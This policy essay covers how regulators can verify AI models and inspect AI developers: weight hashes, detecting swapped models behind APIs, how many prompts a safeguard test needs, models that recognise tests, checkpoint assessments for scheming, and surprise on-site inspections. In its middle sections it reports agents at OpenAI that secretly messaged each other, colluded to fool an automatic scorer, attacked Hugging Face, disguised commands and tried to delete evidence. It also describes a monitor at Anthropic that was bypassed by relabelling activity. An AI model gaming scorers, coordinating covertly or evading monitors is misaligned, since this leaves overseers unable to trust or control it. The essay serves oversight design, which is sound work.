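For an open model, anyone can then download the file and compare its hash. A closed model stays on the developer's computers, so either an inspector or the hardware has to check the hash there. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that can run a model in a protected area and confirm which weights they have loaded. In a test with a small model, this protection reduced output by less than 3% when the chip handled 64 requests at once. But the developer has to agree to use such a system, and the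 regulator has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

A matching hash proves only that the weights are the same. Developers also give a model standing instructions, connect it to tools such as web search, and add filters that block dangerous answers. In July 2025, xAI's Grok chatbot posted antisemitic messages on X. The company blamed a code change outside the model that had been live for 16 hours, and comparing hashes of the weights would not have detected it.

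The developer should also record the instructions, filters and tools it used in the test. It may change these often, sometimes to close a security hole, so a mismatch between the tested and released versions shouldn't automatically suspend the approval. Instead, the developer should log every change and repeat a short set of tests when it loosens a safeguard, as it would after a model update.

### Changes after the test

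Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked GPT-4 the same questions in March and June 2023. OpenAI sold the model under the same name in both months, but its accuracy at telling whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%, and it became less willing to answer sensitive questions. A regulator relying on a March test would have been wrong about some of the model's behaviour by June, although these results don't show that GPT-4 got worse overall.

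*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, proposes retesting a model after significant changes, including major updates, new tools and fine-tuning for a particular field. It also proposes retesting when outsiders discover new ways around a model's safeguards, because a model can become more dangerous without any change by its developer.

A regulator that relies on the developer to report changes won't know about all of them. It can check by buying access as an ordinary customer, without saying who it is, and repeating some of the tests. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three unofficial resellers this way. The resellers claimed to provide access to well-known models, and the researchers didn't tell them about the audit because that might have changed the service. Of 24 services, 11 failed a check that identifies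 a model from its answers, and 3 more differed substantially from the official model. On one set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers.

These results don't show that developers swap their own models. Zhang and colleagues also caution that the identity check is probabilistic and can't prove that a reseller intended to deceive. A service that passes may use a different model the following week, so the regulator has to keep making test purchases.

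An anonymous customer usually sees only a model's text, which is weak evidence of small changes to the model. Cai and colleagues trained programs to tell a model's answers from those of a compressed copy, which is cheaper to run. The programs did no better than guessing, although similar ones had distinguished completely different models about 98% of the time. Some services also report the probability the model assigned to each word, which is stronger evidence, but many don't.

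A swap that affects only some requests is harder still to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that requires a copy of the advertised model. The auditor calculates how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it, adjusts for ordinary differences in settings, and counts the answers that are still very surprising. When another model answered 10% of 200 requests, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting the swap in 13 of 16 experimental settings. The 200 requests cost less than $0.16.

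But the test failed completely in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model. It also wrongly flagged some honest services up to 6.9% of the time, so a positive result should lead to a closer check, not a fine. In the main comparison, an adapted version of an older method from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) caught none of the 10% substitutions. TokenRhythm ran that comparison itself, so someone else should repeat it.

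A member of the public can't use the new test on a closed model, because the developer doesn't release the weights. A regulator could, if the law gave it a securely stored copy of the approved version. It would also need legal permission to open anonymous accounts, since a developer may require customers to prove their identity before using its riskiest features. The regulator should use several accounts at different times, because developers often try out an update on some customers first.

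### How many prompts are enough

If a safeguard fails on a share *p* of prompts, the chance that it passes on all of *n* independent random prompts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester must send enough prompts to reduce that figure to 5%.

| Failure rate | Prompts needed | Failures per million prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 50 (2%) | 149 | 20,000 |
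| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 100 |

If all 149 prompts pass, the tester can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 2%. But a service that received a million such prompts a day could still fail on nearly 20,000 of them, so 149 prompts are far too few to test a safeguard against serious harm.

Finding out whether a safeguard has become weaker takes even more prompts. If its failure rate doubled from 2% to 4% after an update, the tester would have to send about 1,100 prompts to each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

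These figures hold only if the tester notices every failure and the prompts are independent. If an automatic grader misses a fifth of the failures, the tester needs 186 prompts instead of 149. If the safeguard's failures depend on topic rather than wording, a tester who rewords each of ten questions fifteen times learns little more from the resulting 150 prompts than from the original ten.

A clean result applies only to the kind of prompt the tester drew at random. Someone who wants a model's help with a crime won't choose prompts at random, and will keep trying until one works. So testers also need experts who deliberately look for weaknesses, and there is no formula for how long they should look.

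*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists other assumptions behind a clean result. The testers must have thought of all the relevant dangers and got the best performance out of the model that anyone could. A model that fails the test task must also be unable to carry out the real one. Barnett and Thiergart would require developers to justify such assumptions publicly, and to stop development if they can't. They think many of these assumptions can't be justified well at present, so a strict version of this rule would stop most of the industry. Publishing the assumptions would still help, because a regulator could see which ones its approval depends on.

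### Models that recognise a test

A larger sample doesn't help much if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability, called evaluation awareness, by showing 12 models transcripts of conversations and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect detection 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest closed model from each developer did better than its predecessors.

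A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, but some models do. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of certain runs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the share rose from 20% to 80% during training. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites roughly 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one test. Since the tests differed, these numbers don't show whether awareness is rising or falling. They also leave out cases where a model recognised a test but didn't write that down.

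The evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is mixed. Studies cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) added or removed thoughts about being tested in models' written reasoning. In one study this changed how often models acted covertly, but in another it had little or no effect on the answers of open models. According to *The Evaluation Differential*, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research found that training against covert behaviour reduced it but also made models more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

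*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator concluded it could not assess a frontier model's alignment, because the model's frequent remarks about being tested made the results unreliable. A regulator should leave evaluators free to reach that conclusion, because a contract that requires a verdict will force them to give one even when the test hasn't worked.

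Suppose a safeguard fails on 2% of ordinary prompts, but the model recognises 80% of test prompts as tests and the safeguard never fails on those. The failure rate under test is then 0.4%, so the tester needs 748 prompts instead of 149 for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. If the model recognised every test prompt, the tester would never see a failure.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that recognised emissions tests, but a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Heavy fines for deception may therefore do little to prevent this, and testers have to make their tests harder to recognise.

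Keeping the questions secret helps, because a model may have seen published ones in training. But once testers send a question to a developer's service, the developer has a copy, so the testers have to keep writing new ones. The new questions may be easier or harder than the old ones, so testers should give both sets to the same model before comparing scores. Developers can't point out mistakes in questions they haven't seen, so independent experts should review the questions in confidence.

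Testers can also base their questions on real conversations, with the users' permission. Li and colleagues built their tool partly to show which tests are easiest for models to recognise, so testers could rewrite or drop them. Testers need to use the tool carefully, because models judged ordinary conversations differently depending on which model had written the answers. That factor accounted for about 11% of the variation in one experiment.

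Realistic tests work best for common problems, such as bad medical advice. Very few ordinary users ask for help with a biological weapon, so a test for that danger will probably always look unusual. Testers should report both the result and how often the model recognised that it was being tested. If it did so often, they should rely less on a result that shows no problem.

### Looking at earlier versions

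Contag and colleagues could find cheating code by analysing a car's software, but nobody can yet read a model's weights in the same way. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outsiders examine the training as well as the final model, mainly to detect scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developer didn't intend. By the last checkpoint, the model may misbehave only when it is unlikely to be caught, and its reasoning may be too obscure for testers to follow. An earlier checkpoint might still show the problem openly, so testing only the final one would be too late.

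Apollo Research describes three kinds of assessment:

- checkpoint tests, in which outsiders question earlier versions of the model, or the developer runs the outsiders' tests and returns the results;
- data inspections, in which outsiders examine the training material, the tasks and how the developer rewarded the model;
- process reviews, in which the developer shares a record of the problems it saw during training and what it did about them.

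The process review addresses a problem that the other two cannot fully reveal. A developer that corrects every visible fault may gradually produce a model that only looks good on the developer's checks, even if each correction was sensible. A record would show how often the developer made such corrections, though Apollo Research says nobody yet knows how much correction is too much.

Developers will worry most about data inspections, because an outsider who sees a trade secret can't forget it. Apollo Research suggests inspecting old training runs or small portions of the data first. Developers could begin checkpoint tests immediately. Tests of the finished model often delay its release, but checkpoint tests need not, because they can run during training.

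The argument assumes that scheming is easier to spot during training than afterwards. Apollo Research thinks this is likely but says it is very uncertain, and that nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge in real use. It also plans to carry out these assessments itself, so it would benefit from demand for them. I still find the case for checkpoint tests persuasive, because they cost little compared with training a frontier model and could reveal something that no later test can.

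A regulator shouldn't automatically refuse approval because of a bad result from an early checkpoint, since the developer may have properly fixed the fault. The developer should have to explain the fix, and the evaluator should test the final model for the same fault in new situations.

Outsiders also need to know that they are seeing the real checkpoints. The developer could send the regulator a hash of each checkpoint when saving it, before anyone knows which ones the evaluator will ask for. The evaluator could then choose several at random and check that the files match their hashes.

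## Inspecting AI developers without notice

A test of the released model can't show what else a developer does with its models, or how closely it monitors them. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, to measure how well some of its models could hack software. It meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found that they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many had impossible tasks, and they worked together on ways to fool the automatic scorer. About 700 later attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked.

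The attack lasted two and a half days according to Hugging Face's own analysis, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, but five days according to Mitchell's article on the White House framework. The Decoder also reported that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

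Testers who question a finished model over the internet would have missed all this, because the main model in the attack was internal and the fault lay partly in OpenAI's package store and monitoring. OpenAI has also said its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. An inspector who could read the training records in June might have found the problem a month before the attack.

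### Inspectors who work on site

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations at least two resident inspectors at every US nuclear plant, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper led by the research institute GovAI. Federal rules give these inspectors the same immediate access to the plant as regular employees, once they have passed the usual identity and safety checks. The plant's staff may not announce that an inspector has arrived unless she asks them to, so workers don't know when she will walk into the control room.

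To keep resident inspectors from growing too close to a plant's staff, the NRC has long limited them to about seven years at a site. It also sends specialists from its regional offices to do some inspections. Even so, the residents at Davis-Besse missed the acid damage to the reactor lid.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) keeps examiners permanently inside national banks with more than $500 billion in assets. It usually replaces the examiner in charge after about five years. For a year after leaving, certain senior examiners may not take paid work from a bank they supervised.

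In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, although dozens of examiners worked inside the bank. A Senate subcommittee found that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had failed to notice when the bank's reports were missing or left out key information, and had tolerated the bank's resistance to its requests. The examiners needed to ask for figures the bank had not offered and to treat a missing report as a warning, and rotating them would not have fixed their failure to do so.

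### What evaluators found at Anthropic and OpenAI

In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. The monitor checked only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Changing a single setting gave an agent's activity a different label, so the monitor did not check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems. METR also found that the actions of some helper agents were not monitored, and Anthropic fixed that flaw in less than 24 hours.

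The results went into METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assesses whole companies instead of single models. METR designed the assessment to be repeated periodically, regardless of what the companies release.

A similar exercise at OpenAI ran from 21 July to 11 August, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, each sent one researcher. They worked under escort, on OpenAI computers that never left the building. The flaws they found included one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed the flaws in its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, and the two organisations had no right to reveal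 where OpenAI had cut it.

When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set the period the investigation covered and at first planned for two days on site. The investigators started with about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, and on the last visit it gave them 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board. They spent six days on site in all, and they say both extra visits led them to expand and revise the report significantly. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the public would have had a much weaker account.

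The investigators could not question the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the attack. They also had to ask for data instead of fetching it themselves. There was so much to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, and they sometimes took a while to catch the agents' mistakes. OpenAI could remove anything from the report that was not already public, except the basic terms of the work.

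As usual, METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It stood by its conclusions but admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of its drafting and editing choices. Other evaluators had told Bauer-Kahan, the California Assembly member, about similar pressure. On the forum LessWrong, a reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash.

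### Promises of employee-like access

On 12 September Dario Amodei said Anthropic would give an outside team desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its own risk assessors, with no end date. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" the same day. Anthropic has since begun this arrangement with METR and Accenture, which is also its business partner.

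A few weeks later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI said it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but told him this only verbally and gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of its intellectual property.

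OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the three had described. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and remained committed to outside assessors. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company did not say whether it had told the three what the further breach was.

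Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. It may have good reasons, including the privacy of the people involved. But employees who don't know which conversation could get them fired will tell an evaluator very little. Before an assessment begins, the company and the evaluator should agree in writing on what staff may say and on someone outside the company who will settle disputes. The agreement would also protect the company, since an employee who leaked something unrelated couldn't claim to have been cooperating with the evaluator.

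### OpenAI's November programme

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, the four organisations can see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the staff responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and can choose its own priorities within that run.

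Apollo's conversations with OpenAI employees are strictly limited. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reported. Apollo may publish what it learns from a conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, according to Mowshowitz.

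Mother Jones reported that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or trade secrets. Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but OpenAI and the assessors announced these limits themselves.

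Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read Slack, where employees discuss their work. Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to quietly walk back. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

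The critics are right that this isn't the access an employee has. It may still be enough to check particular claims, such as whether OpenAI's monitors catch a certain kind of behaviour. But an evaluator who can look only where the company has agreed is unlikely to find a problem the company doesn't know about, like a message board hidden in a package store.

### Seven design questions

Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a developer and its evaluators should settle beforehand.

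| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on what agents can do, model alignment | All three, as a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the access of employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, until they finish, permanently | Permanently |
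| When do they come? | By invitation, on a schedule, after certain events, without notice | A schedule plus reviews after events, until permanent access is possible |
| What terms apply? | Access, security, independence, legal protection | All agreed in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, the fact of the review, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, the government | The employee first, then the board, and the government in the worst cases |

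Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI meets some of these recommendations. Apollo will publish two reports covering its methods and limitations, including the questions it couldn't answer. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. However, four months is far from permanent, and the rules on conversations are much tighter than those for an employee. Apollo also wants outsiders to examine models during training, which will be hard for later models if the work ends after four months.

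The GovAI paper supports surprise inspections less strongly than one might expect. It points out that a developer that decides when to invite evaluators can choose times when it expects a good result. A fixed schedule prevents this, but gives the company time to tidy its documents and influence how staff behave. Reviews triggered by events such as a big gain in capability or a failed safeguard bring evaluators in when the risk has changed, but often only the developer knows that such an event has happened.

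Charnock and colleagues define an unannounced assessment as one where the developer knows that a visit may come within an agreed period but not exactly when. They think this would give a truer picture of normal conditions and encourage good habits between visits. They leave it out of their main recommendation because the developer may need time to vet the visitors, prepare computers, free staff, or even pause a large training run. They also expect developers to be less willing to volunteer for it, and think surprise adds little when evaluators check something that is hard to change quickly.

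Most of these burdens arise because the developer doesn't know the inspectors. Once a developer has vetted a team and given it desks and laptops, as Anthropic has promised to do, a surprise check should be little more of a burden than a planned one. Even a permanent team still needs to make surprise checks. Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may move sensitive discussions to places where evaluators can't see them, and the losses at JPMorgan show how much a bank can leave out of its regular reports.

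Unannounced inspections are most useful for checking things a developer can change in minutes, such as monitor settings, its agents' permissions, or the number of people who can copy a model's weights. They matter less for training data or saved checkpoints, especially if the regulator already holds their hashes.

### A procedure for surprise inspections

The following procedure combines rules for nuclear plants, banks, mines and medical devices with what evaluators learned at AI developers in 2026. Nobody has tried it as a whole.

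1. A law or contract lets inspectors enter, read records and question staff without asking permission each time. A refusal counts as a failed inspection.
2. The regulator vets a small team beforehand. The developer gives each member a badge, a computer that stays on site, and accounts that can read its systems but not change them.
3. The developer copies records of its agents' actions, their permissions and its monitor settings to storage that neither staff nor agents can alter. It sends the regulator a hash of each day's records.
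4. A random draw decides when the inspectors act. Only the people who will take part know the result.
5. On arrival, the inspectors hand over a list of requests, some of them chosen at random, with a short deadline for each.
6. A second team repeats part of some inspections without having seen the first team's report.
7. The inspectors report a serious problem to a named executive within a day, and to the board if the company has not dealt with it within a week. If the danger is immediate, they also tell the regulator at once.
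8. The regulator can delay a model's release while a serious problem remains. The delay ends after 14 days unless the regulator gives written reasons, which the developer can challenge in court.

A law would be a firmer basis than a contract, because a developer can decline to renew a contract after a bad report. In California, the expert group's advice on compulsory evaluators was due in November. The state also sued OpenAI that month, and its attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records, but only after something has gone wrong. Until a law exists, the contract should at least require whichever side ends it to give several months' notice and a public explanation.

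Regional inspectors in the nuclear industry are a good model for the team. Two resident inspectors could learn the developer's systems and help a visiting group, which would carry out most of the surprise checks. Residents should leave after perhaps three years, since AI systems change faster than reactors, and they should leave at different times so that one of them always knows the developer well. After leaving, they should wait a year before working for any developer.

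Preserving records matters because AI agents can tamper with them. METR estimated that in at least 7% of the transcripts it examined, an agent had disguised actions by running a different command from the one shown. The agents seem to have done this only in small experiments, but some also tried to delete evidence. Other activity was missing because the agents' software environments had reset. A hash would show whether anyone had changed a record later, but not whether the record was true when it was made. The developer should therefore record agents' actions from outside their environment, for example by logging their network traffic, instead of relying on the agents' own transcripts.

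If a company keeps good records, inspectors can also examine its past activity without notice. They can choose a random hour from the last three months and ask for everything that a group of agents did in it. The company can't prepare for this because it has already recorded the events.

In the first hour after arriving, the inspectors should copy the settings that the developer could change fastest. They could then have an agent attempt a harmless but forbidden action, and measure whether the monitor detects it and how long a person takes to respond. The inspectors should keep a sealed list of their actions and open it afterwards. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could tag such tests so that staff can filter out the alerts, but staff who can see the tag would know it's a test. The inspectors should also choose for themselves whom to interview, including people who operate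 the monitors at night.

A regulator can use the second team's results to estimate how many flaws both teams missed. Suppose the first team finds 8 flaws and the second finds 6, of which 4 are the same. The second team has found half of the flaws that the first team found, so it has probably found about half of all the flaws, which makes the total about 12. The two teams have found 10 between them, which leaves about 2. The number left is probably higher, because both teams will tend to miss the flaws that are harder to find.

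Inspectors also need to know that a warning will reach someone who can act on it. METR's public report on Anthropic describes no formal way to escalate a finding that the company declined to fix, though Anthropic quickly fixed the most urgent findings. The power to delay a release is the harshest part of the procedure, but it is less strict than the rule for US slaughterhouses, which may not process animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present.

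### How often to inspect

Suppose the regulator wants to make about four surprise inspections a year. It could hold a draw every week with a 1 in 13 chance of an inspection, which gives an average of exactly four in 52 weeks. But the weeks before a release matter most, because a developer in a hurry may loosen its controls, and a delay can still keep the model off the market. If this period lasts six weeks, the chance of no inspection in it is

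(12/13)^6 ≈ 62%.

For a 90% chance of at least one inspection during the six weeks, the regulator needs a weekly inspection chance *p* of about 32%, the solution to (1 − *p*)^6 = 0.1.

| Weekly chance of an inspection | Average number a year | Chance of none in six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 13 (7.7%) | 4 | 62% |
| 20% | 10.4 | 26% |
| 32% | 16.6 | 10% |

The regulator doesn't need to keep the weekly chance of inspection at 32% all year. If a developer releases three models a year, the higher rate would apply for 18 weeks and the lower one for the other 34, averaging about 8.4 inspections a year. That is about half as many as if the higher rate applied all year. The developer would have to announce each planned release six weeks ahead. If it could give only two weeks' notice, the 32% rate would leave a 46% chance of no inspection in that time, and the regulator would have to raise the weekly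 chance to 68% to give the same protection as with six weeks' notice.

An inspection can also miss the problem. If each inspection has an 80% chance of finding a fault that lasts the full six weeks, a 32% weekly inspection rate gives about an 83% chance of finding it. Raising that chance to 90% requires a weekly rate of 40%. These figures assume that inspections are independent, which is too optimistic if the inspectors look in the same place every time.

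A weekly draw also has a weakness if inspectors never come twice in the same week, because after a Monday visit staff know they are safe until the following Monday. A daily draw with a 7.4% chance of a visit gives the same 90% chance of at least one visit over 30 working days, and staff can never rule out a visit the next working day.

Even frequent visits will miss short incidents. The agents at OpenAI used their main message board from 8 to 13 July, and an inspector who visited one week in 13 would have had about an 8% chance of visiting that week. Inspectors who came in August could still have found the messages in the preserved records, but the attack would have been over by then. Inspections therefore can't replace monitoring by the developer itself, though they can show whether that monitoring works.

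### Objections

CNA reported that AI companies fear evaluators could take their secrets to rivals. An inspector on site may overhear plans unrelated to safety, and the developer cannot take that knowledge back. The developer can limit the damage by logging what she opens and checking any material before it leaves the building. In US patent cases, outside experts already read the other side's source code on secured computers and are not allowed to take copies away. Charnock and colleagues add that an inspector who has to wait before joining a competitor could in some respects pose less risk than an employee who can move there directly.

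Another worry is that an honest inspection report could be published or used as evidence against the developer in a lawsuit. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues think developers mostly have to accept this risk, since assessments are meant to find problems. A law requiring all leading developers to admit inspectors would at least prevent any of them from gaining an advantage by refusing.

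Security is a stronger objection, because every account that can read sensitive systems gives attackers another way in. But remote evaluation may be riskier, because evaluators often need login details that work over the internet, and an attacker who steals those could use them from anywhere. An inspector's account should work only from a computer in the developer's building and only for the systems she covers. It should not give access to the model's weights unless she is inspecting how the company protects them.

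Experts are also scarce. Suppose there are six developers, each with three releases a year, and each inspection takes three people three days on site, plus two days of preparation and writing for each day on site. At 8.4 inspections a year per developer, this would require about six full-time inspectors. Two resident inspectors at each developer would add 12, for a total of 18. On the earlier assumption of $250,000 a year for each specialist, they would cost $4.5 million a year, less than half the current budget of the US centre for testing AI. Money is therefore a smaller obstacle than finding 18 people who understand the systems and don't depend on the companies.

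Most surprise inspections would not delay a release, because they run alongside the developer's own work. False alarms are a bigger concern. If one inspection in 20 wrongly reported a serious problem, the 32% weekly rate would needlessly delay about 9% of releases. The second team should therefore take no more than a few days to check any finding that could stop a release. The full 14-day delay is expensive for a company racing its rivals, but a developer that fixes the problem sooner can release sooner.

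If a US developer refuses to let in inspectors who rely on a law, they may need a warrant. The random draw could help them get one in advance, as it can for OSHA. But a developer can close an inspector's computer accounts in seconds, before any judge can act. The law or contract should therefore bar the developer from releasing any new model until it restores access, unless the inspector's account has been stolen.
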